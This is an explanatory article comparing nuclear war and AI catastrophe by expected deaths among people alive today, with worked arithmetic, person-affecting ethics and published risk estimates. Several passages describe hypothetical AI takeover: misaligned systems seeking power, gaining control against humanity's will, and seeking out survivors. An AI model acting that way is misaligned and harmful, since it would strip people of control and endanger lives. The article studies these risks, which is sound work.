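# Nuclear war and AI catastrophe compared by expected deaths among people alive today

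## What it means to compare the two risks by deaths among people alive today

Nuclear war and a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) are two of the few events that could kill billions of people within a few years. In a war between the United States and Russia, the explosions would kill many millions, and smoke from burning cities might darken and cool the planet enough to ruin harvests far from any target. An AI catastrophe has no precedent. The best-known scenario is AI takeover, in which systems more capable than people gain control over humanity against its will and perhaps kill some or all of it. In other scenarios, people use AI to make weapons or start wars.

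Governments and donors with limited money have to decide how much to spend on reducing each risk. Those who put AI first often argue that human extinction would prevent a vast number of future people from ever living, and that AI seems more likely than nuclear war to cause it. Someone who gives those possible people no weight need only compare how many people alive today each risk can be expected to kill.

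### Parfit's three outcomes

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of the argument from the future in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the 99% war and the total one was very much greater. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If 1% survive and rebuild, nearly all of human history may still lie ahead.

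About 8.3 billion people are alive today. A war that killed 99% of them would cause 8.2 billion deaths, and extinction would add the remaining 83 million. If only people alive today count, the first loss is 99 times as large as the second. Counting future people reverses the comparison. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* describes a future in which Earth supports ten billion people per century for a billion years, or 10<sup>17</sup> lives in total. Extinction would prevent those lives, a loss about 12 million times as large as the 8.2 billion deaths.

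That reversal requires the population to recover after the war. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, examined this assumption in standard population models. In a Malthusian model, where natural resources cap the population, numbers recover after any shock short of extinction. In other models, they may not. If a war destroyed people and capital in equal proportion, each surviving worker would have as much land and machinery as before, and the same economic reasons to have children or not. The population would then stay lower by that proportion permanently. A war that killed 99% of people would also reduce the future population by 99%, so the step from peace to that war would be larger than the step from that war to extinction, even with every later generation included. Counting only deaths among people alive today avoids the question of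 whether the population would recover.

Parfit was right about what most people think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of his outcomes to a British sample, with 80% killed in place of 99%. Among participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the greater difference was between 80% and 100% killed. That figure rose to 47% when the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them, and to 50% when participants read a short reminder of the long-term consequences. It reached 77% when participants were told that humanity would have a wonderful future if it survived. Schubert and colleagues concluded that, without prompting, people focus on the immediate deaths. Counting only people alive today is thus close to most people's first reaction. But because a short text can change that reaction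 so much, it is weak evidence that they reject the value of future lives.

In practice, ranking the two risks depends on how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set the threshold for a global catastrophe at five billion deaths. If only people alive today count, extinction would mean 8.3 billion deaths, making it roughly 1.66 times as bad as a catastrophe at that threshold. If future generations also count, it could be millions of times as bad.

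Counting expected deaths among people alive today raises the relative importance of nuclear war most, because a nuclear war could kill billions but is unlikely to kill everyone. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which Shulman and Thornley cite, illustrate this. Ord gives a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years, but only a 0.1% chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, which is a hundred times higher. If the war would kill 5.5 billion people and the AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the expected deaths are 275 million from nuclear war and 830 million from AI, or about three times as many.

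### Reasons for leaving the future out

People arrive at a count of the living by several routes, and the routes part company over deaths that lie decades ahead.

One is a moral position, the person-affecting view. It usually starts from two claims, that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. If both are true, preventing happy people from being born is not a loss in itself. Thornley quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this view: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

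The view comes in several versions. Presentism gives full weight only to people who exist now. Necessitarianism gives full weight to everyone whose existence does not depend on the choice at hand. Actualism includes everyone who does or will in fact exist, and comparativism includes people who exist in both of the outcomes being compared. If a child born in 2035 dies in a nuclear war in 2050, a presentist in 2026 does not count that death. Under the other three versions, the death counts if the child would have been born whether or not anyone worked to prevent the war.

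Applied strictly, that proviso could leave a necessitarian with few future people to count. Parfit pointed out that policies easily change who is born, since they change who meets whom and when. A large enough policy against war would therefore replace most of the children of the 2030s with different children. What Thornley calls wide views avoid excluding them by pairing each person in one outcome with a counterpart in the other, even when the two are different people.

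In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) considered how timing matters under different person-affecting views. When he wrote, extinction would have meant 7.6 billion premature deaths, a vast harm on any of these views. But presentists see less value in preventing a catastrophe ten years from now than in preventing one today, because some people alive now will have died by then and their replacements carry little weight. Their horizon is therefore fairly short. For someone who counts necessary people, meaning those who will exist whatever we choose, a bomb set to explode in a thousand years still does harm.

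Neartermism is a different position, although the labels are often confused. The entry *Ethics of existential risk* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, uses "near-termist" and "person-affecting" as two names for the argument from people alive now. Neartermists set priorities by effects on people alive now or soon. Some do this on moral grounds. Others doubt that anyone can predict how today's choices will affect future people, but think those people matter just as much and would not object to counting a child born in 2035.

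Ordinary government practice leads to a similar focus on people alive today, without relying on any theory of population. When a US agency assesses a safety rule, it asks how much citizens will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, and uses the answer to calculate the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million. Agencies also discount later benefits, at rates between 2% and 7% a year in the guidance that Shulman and Thornley describe. A death averted in twenty years counts for about a quarter as much as one averted today at a 7% rate, and about two-thirds as much at 2%. A high discount rate therefore gives more weight to whichever danger comes sooner, and does so much more strongly than presentism does.

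Shulman and Thornley defend this practice on democratic grounds. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to impose extreme costs on its present citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept this. Survey evidence fits the claim. In one study from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), Americans ranked eight public priorities, and preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. But when another American sample was asked about preventing extinction in isolation, 63% agreed that it should be the very highest priority.

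### Expected deaths and the break-even probability

Presentism gives the strictest count, so it makes a convenient standard:

**Expected deaths = sum over years of (chance that year) × (number killed) × (share of the present generation still alive)**

The chance is the probability, as seen from today, that the catastrophe happens in that year. The number killed is how many people it would kill in a population of today's size. The last factor excludes people who will already have died of something else. It starts at 1 and falls toward zero over a century. Every death has the same weight, whether the victim is eight or eighty. A count of life-years, which matters when costs are considered, would weight the two deaths differently.

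In a world of 8.3 billion people, a 0.38% chance each year of a war that kills 5.5 billion gives about 21 million expected deaths a year. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) gives the yearly chance for a US–Russian war, and the death toll is the same researcher's estimate for the famine that would follow. Experts dispute both figures, and later sections examine them.

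The chance of such a war over twenty years is slightly less than twenty times the yearly 0.38%, because only the first war counts. The chance of getting through all twenty years without one is 0.9962<sup>20</sup>, or 92.7%. That leaves a 7.3% chance of war and, ignoring natural deaths, about 400 million expected deaths. This is an average over roughly 93 in 100 possible futures in which nobody dies in this war and seven in which 5.5 billion people do.

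The break-even probability is the chance of an AI catastrophe at which its expected deaths equal those from nuclear war over the same period:

**Break-even probability = (chance of the war × number the war kills) ÷ (number the AI catastrophe kills)**

If the AI catastrophe kills everyone, the break-even probability in this example is 400 million divided by 8.3 billion, or about 4.9%. Anyone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe in the next twenty years above 4.9% should expect more deaths from AI than from nuclear war. The threshold depends on the fraction of people killed, and for an AI catastrophe that kills half of humanity it is 9.7%. An AI takeover that leaves everyone alive adds no deaths, however bad it may be in other ways. This matters for reading forecasts, because many estimates of AI risk combine extinction with permanent loss of human control.

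Natural deaths change the result only slightly over two decades. Shulman and Thornley use a projection in which 6.45% of Americans alive today die of other causes within ten years. If the whole world followed that rate for twenty years, the 400 million would fall to about 375 million. Expected deaths from AI would fall too, and if both dangers were spread evenly over the period, the break-even probability would stay at 4.9%. If the entire AI danger fell in the twentieth year, about an eighth of the present generation would already have died, and the break-even probability would rise to 5.2%. The effect would be far larger over a century, because few people alive today will live to the end of it.

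### Three traps in the arithmetic

Published forecasts are rarely in the form the formula needs. Using them carelessly can change the break-even probability more than any ethical disagreement among people who count only deaths among those alive today.

The most common mistake is to attach the death toll of a full-scale war to the probability of any nuclear use. Rethink Priorities put the yearly chance of nuclear war of any kind at 1.1%, nearly three times its 0.38% for a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. Pairing that 1.1% with 5.5 billion deaths raises the twenty-year break-even probability from 4.9% to about 13%, although many of the wars it counts would be far smaller. The gap between the chance of any deadly use and the chance of a catastrophe is wider in a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with domain experts and superforecasters, people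 with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. The superforecasters' median was a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, and a 0.5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by then. The 0.38% also includes limited exchanges, so it belongs with a toll averaged over exchanges of every size, not the toll of the worst.

Probabilities over periods of different length also can't be compared directly. Ord's 5% covers a century, while the Rethink Priorities figure of 0.38% covers a single year. A probability *P* over *n* years is equivalent to a constant yearly rate of 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>. Ord's estimate is therefore about 0.05% a year, a seventh of the Rethink Priorities rate, and 0.38% a year becomes 32% over a century. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 4% chance both to a single deadly weapon by 2030 and to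 a nuclear catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100, but the yearly rate for the catastrophe is about ten times lower because the period is longer.

The conversion also assumes that the risk is constant over time. Shulman and Thornley use it to turn a 17% risk per century from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war combined into 1.85% per decade, and they add that the most dangerous years for AI might be more than a decade away. Constant risk is a reasonable simplification for a standing nuclear arsenal but a poor one for AI, which changes every few months. A forecast of AI risk by 2100 is therefore not enough on its own to estimate how much of that risk falls in the next twenty years.

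Some catastrophes count as both nuclear war and AI catastrophe. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* includes among AI dangers automated systems that miscalculate, or that undermine nuclear deterrence, and so lead to unintended escalation. A forecaster of nuclear war would naturally include the same event. If both do, the same deaths are counted twice in any total and blur any comparison. Careful question wording does not always prevent this overlap. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, researchers asked about a catastrophe from any source that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and separately about one "directly caused by AI". Respondents still have to decide whether AI "directly caused" a war that began with a faulty AI warning system.

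Either assignment can work if the same rule applies throughout, but the choice affects the ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the war risk in the worked example, or about 40 million expected deaths, comes from wars that AI sets off. If deaths are counted by the weapon that kills, these stay in the nuclear total, and the break-even probability remains 4.9%. If deaths are counted by what started the war, these move from the nuclear total to the AI total, which narrows the gap by 80 million. All other AI catastrophes together would then need a probability of only 3.9% for the two totals to be equal.

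## The case that nuclear war ranks level with AI or above it

In February 2022, just after Russia put its nuclear forces on alert, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Are nuclear weapons or Rogue AI the more dangerous risk?* (2022) that nuclear war was "the much greater large-scale risk, by far". He argued that nuclear weapons work and that governments could use them without any new technology. He thought the chance of their use that week was low, but asked readers to imagine similar crises recurring over a few centuries, with more nuclear powers each time. He mainly doubted that anyone could foresee what AI would do. He was writing nine months before ChatGPT came out, and that doubt holds up less well today than the rest of his argument. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than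 one caused by AI.

### Weapons that exist and a risk that returns every year

Cowen's conclusion is easier to defend if only people alive today count, though he did not limit himself to them. A 5% chance of killing everyone alive and the certain death of 5% of them both mean 415 million expected deaths, so on this count the first is no worse than the second.

Rankings based on extinction risk leave out nearly all the deaths expected from nuclear weapons, because nearly all of those deaths would come from wars that humanity survives. *Nuclear weapons*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20–50% and the existential risk from one at about 0.01%, which is at least 2,000 times smaller.

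Nuclear war also remains a risk for as long as the arsenals exist, whereas many people who worry about AI see its development as a danger that humanity faces only once. The 7.3% chance of a US–Russian war over twenty years grows to 14% over forty. If the whole AI danger fell within the first twenty years, extending the count to forty would raise the break-even probability from 4.9% to about 9.4%, or somewhat less after accounting for natural deaths. Extending it further, to Cowen's few centuries, would add little because hardly anyone alive now will live to see them. AI risk may also recur, if each new generation of systems brings its own chance of disaster.

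Estimates for full-scale war leave out smaller nuclear wars, which might kill millions without causing a nuclear winter. *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* (2022), an essay from a Cambridge research fellowship, argues for preventing any use of nuclear weapons, on the grounds that one use could escalate or weaken the taboo that has restrained leaders since 1945.

Direct deaths from smaller nuclear wars would add only modestly to the expected total if famine after a full-scale war would kill billions. Rethink Priorities' figures imply a yearly chance of about 0.7% for nuclear wars other than a US–Russian one. If those wars killed 100 million people on average, they would add 700,000 expected deaths a year to the 21 million from a US–Russian war, or about 3%. If a US–Russian war killed 500 million people instead of 5.5 billion, its expected deaths would fall to 1.9 million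 a year, and the smaller wars would add more than a third. The risk of escalation is a good reason to prevent the first use of nuclear weapons, but it adds no further deaths here, because the 0.38% yearly chance of a US–Russian war already includes large wars that began as small ones.

### The heavy-tail argument

A more general argument starts from the sizes of past disasters. Wars and epidemics have killed large fractions of humanity without coming close to ending it. The Second World War killed 2–4% of the world's population, and the Black Death killed somewhere between 17% and 45%. GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) states that for every global risk its author knew of, "with the possible exception of advanced artificial intelligence", extinction was much less likely than a catastrophe that left survivors.

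The mathematical version uses a power law, a distribution in which each multiplication of the death toll by some factor makes the event rarer by a fixed proportion:

**Chance of a toll at least *k* times as large = *k*<sup>−α</sup> × chance of the original toll**

The exponent α is the tail index. A low index means a heavy tail, in which very large events are not much rarer than large ones. *How bad could a war get?* collects six papers and one book that fit power laws to battle deaths per war, with indices from 1.35 to 1.74 and a mean of 1.60. At 1.60, a war ten times as deadly is about 2.5% as likely (10<sup>−1.6</sup>).

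If that index holds for all disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, and any toll beyond the whole population counts as extinction, then one in forty of these disasters would kill everyone. On average they would kill 22% of humanity, and only about a ninth of the expected deaths would come from extinction. Someone trying to save people alive today would therefore do better to look first at catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions or a few billion, and nuclear war is an obvious candidate.

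The result depends on the index. Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* combines wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and finds a heavier tail than for battle deaths alone. Since 1500, events that killed 1% of humanity within a decade have occurred at a rate of about 2% a year, and events that killed 10% at about 0.2%, which implies an index of roughly 1. With that index and the same assumptions as before, extinction would account for 30% of the expected deaths instead of 11%.

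Vasco Grilo, who has written a series of posts on the extreme tail of such risks, thinks even the steeper power law overstates the chance of extinction. A death toll cannot exceed the population, so the curve has to bend down somewhere. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, he points to a similar correction for solar storms, where fitting a more flexible curve cut the estimated risk of an extreme storm by a factor of about a hundred. For *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), he fitted many kinds of distribution to conflict deaths between 1400 and 2000. The median yearly chance of extinction among the best fits was zero. He also found that 98.8% of the expected damage came from years in which conflict killed at least 0.01% of humanity, equivalent to 830,000 people today. The heavy-tail argument is therefore a reason to focus on wars that are much deadlier than the typical one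 but fall well short of extinction.

Grilo applied the argument to AI in an online exchange with a donor who feared extinction. The donor roughly estimated a 30% chance that AI causes extinction and a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. Grilo multiplied these to get a 6% chance of extinction in that decade. If extinction is 2.51% as likely as a disaster killing a tenth of humanity, the chance of the smaller disaster must be 6% divided by 0.0251, or 239%. Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, Grilo concluded that the 6% was far too high.

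Strictly, the 239% is an expected number of disasters, since one decade can hold several. If they struck independently, an average of 2.39 would mean a 91% chance of at least one. The correction hardly rescues the donor's figures, as the expected number of still smaller disasters shows:

| Share of humanity killed | Expected AI disasters in ten years, index 1.6 | Expected AI disasters in ten years, index 1 |
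|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| At least 10% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| At least 1% | 95 | 6 |
| At least 0.1% | 3,800 | 60 |

Nobody expects a decade with thousands of AI disasters that each kill more than eight million people, so either the 6% is wrong or AI disasters do not follow this power law.

Grilo abandoned the 6% figure after fitting a power law to forecasts of small AI catastrophes on the prediction site Metaculus. The fit gave a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction causes extinction before 2100, or about 330,000 expected deaths. If deaths from AI disasters follow the same tail distribution as battle deaths, counting every disaster that kills at least 1% of humanity raises the total to about 13 million over the rest of the century. Expected deaths from a US–Russian war are 21 million a year, so a single year exceeds that total.

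### Whether past wars are a guide to AI

The donor rejected the power law. In the scenario he thought most likely, superintelligent AI kills either everyone or no one. He put the chance that AI kills around a tenth of humanity within ten years at roughly one in a thousand. Wars vary in size because many separate things determine how far they spread and when they stop. An AI system able to overpower a tenth of humanity against organised resistance could probably overpower the rest, and any motive it had for killing the first tenth might also lead it to continue. Luke Muehlhauser, whom GiveWell quotes, adds that enough people could survive a nuclear war or pandemic in bunkers to preserve the species, while a superintelligent machine could seek out the survivors it saw as threats.

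This is a gap in Grilo's argument, because the battle-death index describes contests between groups of humans with broadly similar abilities. Grilo used a different comparison in his February 2024 post on nuclear tail risk. He thought past wars and terrorist attacks were good evidence that an AI war or terrorist attack would not end humanity. But he thought the greatest danger from AI was that natural selection would favour it over people, and he estimated that risk from how species have died out. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so he started with an extinction risk of one in a million a year, then raised it to one in 100,000 to allow for what is known about AI. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, lists reasons to doubt comparisons with other species as well: biological causes of extinction may differ from those involving AI, and a superhuman system may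 be unlike any intelligent species. The choice of comparison can change the estimate by orders of magnitude, and no data on superhuman AI exist to show which comparison is right.

It can also be wrong to assume that a risk has no common small versions. Smaller asteroids, for example, are far more numerous than larger ones. Toby Ord estimates that in an average century the chance of being hit by an asteroid one to ten kilometres across is 1 in 6,000, and the chance of being hit by a larger one is 1 in 1.5 million, a ratio of 250 to 1. One debater, defending the idea that some risks are all-or-nothing, claimed that an asteroid was less likely to kill about a tenth of humanity than to kill everyone, because only a narrow range of sizes would kill a tenth and everything above a certain size would kill everyone. The debater later withdrew the claim about which outcome was less likely.

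AI could also kill many people without killing everyone. Attackers could use it to make weapons, rival systems of similar strength could check one another, and a series of smaller failures could gradually weaken societies. GiveWell thought deliberate misuse was arguably more likely than extinction caused by a powerful system with the wrong goals, though it called this its most debatable comparison.

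A run of smaller AI disasters would be evidence for the power law, especially if many killed hundreds, fewer killed tens of thousands, and fewer still killed millions, with the largest growing as systems became more capable. Failed takeover attempts that did serious damage before people stopped them would be particularly strong evidence. No AI disaster has yet killed even a thousandth of humanity. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* explains that this record proves little because there are too few deaths to fit a trend, and any trend would describe present systems instead of the future ones people fear. On the all-or-nothing view, no major disasters would be expected before the catastrophe itself. If smaller disasters did begin, they would add to AI's expected deaths, so even strong support for the power law would not automatically put nuclear war ahead.

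Without such a record, estimates of AI risk depend heavily on judgement. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, argues that when threats are ranked by uncertain estimates, the top estimate tends to be too high, because overestimating a threat helps it rank first. In a simple simulation, the top estimate was too high by a median factor of more than 50,000. Dividing a 10% risk by 50,000 would leave 0.0002%. The factor depends on how wide the errors are assumed to be, and titotal warns that it could be orders of magnitude higher or lower. The simulation is a reason to trust very uncertain estimates less, but it doesn't establish how much less.

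Past wars may also be a poor guide to nuclear war. Grilo's 2024 post cites Metaculus forecasts that, if a nuclear weapon kills anyone before 2050, there is a 39% chance of more than 100 offensive detonations by then and an 11% chance of more than 1,000. In these forecasts, passing the tenfold higher threshold is 28% as likely, compared with 2.5% for battle deaths in past wars. The forecasts cover detonations rather than deaths, but the arsenals are ready and escalation can be fast. If deaths rise roughly in proportion to detonations, the largest wars account for most of the expected deaths, which strengthens the case for ranking nuclear war high and weakens the case for worrying about small nuclear wars.

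### Saving current lives without extreme nuclear winter

In his post, Grilo estimated the yearly chance that nuclear war causes extinction at about six in a trillion, and he advised donors concerned with extinction to fund AI work instead. Carl Shulman, Thornley's co-author on government spending against catastrophes, agreed in a reply that people should not treat nuclear war mainly as a direct extinction risk. But he argued that a highly effective way of making nuclear war less likely could save the lives of people alive today more cheaply than GiveWell's recommended charities, and that saving those lives should account for most of what people are willing to pay for it.

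Shulman (2020) had taken a similar view in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, agreeing that current arsenals were very unlikely to cause extinction directly. In a further comment, he put the chance of direct extinction by 2100 so far below 0.1% that he judged nuclear projects mainly by their effect on casualties and disruption. He also warned that the danger could grow. The world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at the Cold War peak, against about 14,000 in 2020, and a richer world could afford far more in a new arms race.

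Preventing nuclear war can be cost-effective even if no famine follows. Suppose a US–Russian war killed 100 million people through its explosions and immediate disruption. If the chance of such a war is 0.38% a year, that is 380,000 expected deaths annually. GiveWell estimated in 2022 that saving a life cost about $4,500, and at that price removing the risk for a year would be worth $1.7 billion. 80,000 Hours puts philanthropic spending on nuclear security at around $30 million a year. That spending would be as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities if it lowered the yearly chance of war from 0.38% to 0.373%. It is hard to know whether it does because, as *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* points out, the people doing the work get no feedback that would show it succeeding.

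The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research's *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* estimates that a $1 million campaign to improve governments' plans for food distribution, trade and farming would avert 6,000 expected deaths, at about $170 each. The campaign would save those lives only in a nuclear or volcanic winter severe enough to ruin harvests. Preventing a nuclear war would also save people in the targeted cities, whether or not the smoke would have reached the stratosphere.

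When Shulman discussed extreme nuclear winter, he wrote that a war that wrecked the NATO countries and Russia could leave China dominant as powerful AI arrived, and that this political shift would matter greatly for the future even if estimates of the winter were exaggerated. He did not rank nuclear war first among risks to people alive today. He thought there were extremely few highly effective ways to prevent it, and that extra philanthropic money could save more current lives if spent on other risks. He had favoured giving nuclear projects less than 1% of what he would give to AI, because he considered the near-term danger from AI larger and more likely, and thought additional work on it would achieve more.

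## The case that AI ranks first even if only living people count

Shulman thought AI was the larger danger in the near term, which is a reason to rank it first even if only living people count. In 2022, several other writers developed this into a general argument. They wrote that advanced AI may well arrive within present lifetimes and kill almost everyone, so people can treat it as urgent without caring about distant generations.

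The blogger Scott Alexander put this bluntly in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He told readers under about fifty that unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with ours, "might kill you and everyone you know". He thought effective altruists were making their case harder by opening with the moral claims of people in the year 30,000. Two months earlier Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had just joined Anthropic, had made the same complaint in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (2022). Nanda is sceptical of total utilitarianism, has some sympathy for person-affecting views and gives people alive now more weight than people in the distant future. He thought these disagreements with other effective altruists made almost no difference to what he should work on. The journalist Matt Yglesias made a similar argument for a wider audience in *What's long-term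 about "longtermism"?* (Slow Boring, 2022).

### From arrival dates to a personal risk of death

The argument starts with when transformative AI might arrive. Alexander relied on a report by Ajeya Cotra, which gave a 10% chance by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Nanda gave a more general reason to expect it within his lifetime. Evolution produced human intelligence under severe limits, such as the energy a brain uses and the width of the birth canal, and engineers face neither of these. AI research was also less than seventy years old, so there would be time to try other methods if the current ones failed.

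AI could cause a catastrophe because developers find it hard to specify the goals they want it to have. A system that can plan, understands its own situation and outperforms people at important tasks could have reason to seek power whatever its goal. Nanda estimated a 10–20% chance of human extinction from AI within his lifetime, and considered even 1% enough to justify working on the problem.

The last premise is that almost everyone would die. Nanda acknowledged that extinction would require killing even people in submarines and bunkers and farmers in Australia. He didn't think the difference between extinction and the collapse of civilisation mattered much, because collapse seemed bad enough to him.

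In July 2022 a pseudonymous 23-year-old in Britain posted a numerical version of the argument on the EA Forum. He multiplied Cotra's probabilities for each year by 7.9%, the chance of existential catastrophe once such AI exists, based on his reading of a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. That gave him a 3.7% chance of dying from AI within thirty years. Using British actuarial tables, he put his chance of dying from anything else at 5.3%. If he died within the thirty years, the chance that AI would be the cause was 3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 5.3), or 41%. No single ordinary cause accounts for more than a quarter of deaths, so each had at most a 1.3% chance of killing him in that period.

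Some readers objected to comparing a forecast of something unprecedented with a count of actual deaths. One calculated that if the AI risk could be ten times higher or lower, the 41% could be anywhere from 6% to 87%. The author replied that such noise doesn't favour either direction, and that people have to compare uncertain risks with familiar ones anyway. That is a fair defence of making the comparison, but the range is too wide to support much confidence in the ranking.

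### Adding nuclear war to the comparison

His calculation also left out nuclear war, which does not appear in actuarial tables. Another reader added it, using a 0.39% yearly chance of a US–Russian exchange and a 50% chance that a given Briton would die in one. Over thirty years, this gives a Briton about a 5.5% chance of dying in a nuclear war, higher than the chance of dying from AI and slightly higher than that from all the ordinary causes together. The author conceded the point and wrote that he had been thinking of estimates of extinction, although his own risk of death depended just as much on disasters that leave survivors.

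For an average person anywhere in the world, the same method ranks nuclear war even further ahead of AI. Rethink Priorities' estimates of a 0.38% annual chance of a US–Russian nuclear war and 5.5 billion deaths if it happens imply a 7.2% chance of dying in one within thirty years, nearly twice the post's figure for AI. But the author thought his AI inputs were too low. He guessed that such AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe once it exists. Those guesses imply a thirty-year risk from AI of at least 12.5%, which is higher than the risk from nuclear war.

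AI can therefore be a serious danger to living people at a much lower probability of extinction than it would need to be the greatest one. Ord told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that even a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than the Second World War caused. But in the worked example, a US–Russian war accounts for about 400 million expected deaths over twenty years. Nanda's 1% is enough for his purpose but too low to rank AI first. If his "lifetime" means another fifty years, the break-even probability on the same nuclear figures is about 11.5%, close to the bottom of his 10–20% range.

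Alexander wrote that nuclear wars and pandemics in the next ten to thirty years might also kill his readers and everyone they knew. He used all three risks to argue that thoughtful short-termists and longtermists would usually fund the same work, and he did not claim that AI ranked first. Ranking AI above nuclear war requires estimates of both risks over the same period.

### Ord's paired estimates

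Toby Ord estimated both risks over the same century and explained his reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020). His 10% estimate for AI combines a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity with a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. The 50% matched surveys of experts and the public. For the 20%, he pointed to the researchers trying to align AI with human values, who found this extremely difficult and were not very hopeful.

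Ord's nuclear estimate combines a 5% chance of full-scale war with a 2% chance that such a war ends humanity's potential. He had expected a higher figure before he researched it. Scientists who study nuclear winter told him they did not see how it could cause extinction, and places such as New Zealand have coasts to fish and are unlikely targets.

These are the estimates that gave three times as many expected deaths from AI. The ratio has two parts:

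**AI deaths ÷ nuclear deaths = (10% ÷ 5%) × (8.3 billion ÷ 5.5 billion) = 2 × 1.5 = 3**

Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to show that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of them within a decade, roughly ten times the risk from car accidents. They assume that each catastrophe kills five billion people, the minimum that meets their threshold, which makes expected deaths from AI twice those from nuclear war. They put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at around 3% a century, lower than Ord's estimate. If the chance of an AI catastrophe stays at 10% and it kills everyone, while nuclear war kills 5.5 billion, expected deaths from AI are five times those from nuclear war.

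Here is how far each of Ord's inputs would have to move, with the others unchanged, before the two risks were level:

| Input | Starting value | Value at which the risks are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe this century | 10% | 3.3% |
| Average share of humanity it kills | 100% | 33% |
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war this century | 5% | 15% |

The table omits the death toll of a nuclear war because no value would change the ranking. Even if the war killed everyone, expected deaths from AI would be twice as high.

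The first row matters because Ord's estimates are rough. He told 80,000 Hours that someone who put the AI risk at 2% would not disagree with him by much, and that the two of them should act in much the same way. But if only living people count, they would disagree about which danger ranks first, because a 2% chance of killing everyone means 166 million expected deaths, compared with 275 million from nuclear war.

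The second row matters because Ord's 20% is the chance that humanity loses control of its future, and people could survive that. A reader of the 2022 forum post raised the same problem with Carlsmith's estimate, which is also mainly about humans losing power. Estimates of the share of people such an event would kill vary widely.

Other estimates conflict most directly with the nuclear one. Rethink Priorities' rate, equivalent to 32% over a century, is more than twice the 15% in the table and would give nuclear war about twice as many expected deaths as AI. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord himself concludes that the risk of nuclear war has risen, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last US–Russian arms control treaty and the withdrawal of a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the field's funding. He gives no new percentage, so it isn't clear how much this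 narrows the gap between 5% and 15%.

The changes he describes in AI lower the risk in some ways and raise it in others. Language models are trained on a vast amount of text about human values and are not designed as agents, so the scenario in his book does not directly apply to them. But a race among a few laboratories has become one among some of the world's largest companies, which now have more reason to cut corners on safety.

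### Altman and Buterin on whether the future changes the order

The same disagreement came up in a 2022 Twitter exchange between Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Altman found the word "longtermism" confusing because most people using it thought AI was dangerous in the very short term. Buterin answered that most of the harm would fall on the trillions of people who would never be born. Altman asked whether the danger of AI killing everyone wasn't already a strong enough reason for concern.

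Buterin said the ranking of nuclear war and human extinction depends on whether future people count, even if both risks deserve attention. A worst-case nuclear war might kill one or two billion people, and extinction would kill eight billion. Counting future people makes the toll of extinction incomparably larger.

His death tolls support Altman's side more than he may have intended. If a nuclear war kills at most two billion people, extinction is at least four times as bad for the living, and AI ranks first whenever its chance of killing everyone is more than a quarter of the chance of the war. On Ord's probabilities, AI would cause at least eight times as many expected deaths. Buterin's point is stronger if the war kills 5.5 billion, because the chance of AI killing everyone would then have to be about two-thirds of the chance of the war for expected deaths to be equal. A longtermist could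 rank AI first even if its probability were a tiny fraction of that.

The forum post *Longtermism and shorttermism can disagree on nuclear war* considers an extreme case, in which a nuclear war would certainly happen but would prevent advanced AI. Its author thinks the two views are very likely to disagree about whether to accept the war if AI's extinction risk is between 0.001% and 10%. Most estimates in this debate are near or above the top of that range, where the author is less sure.

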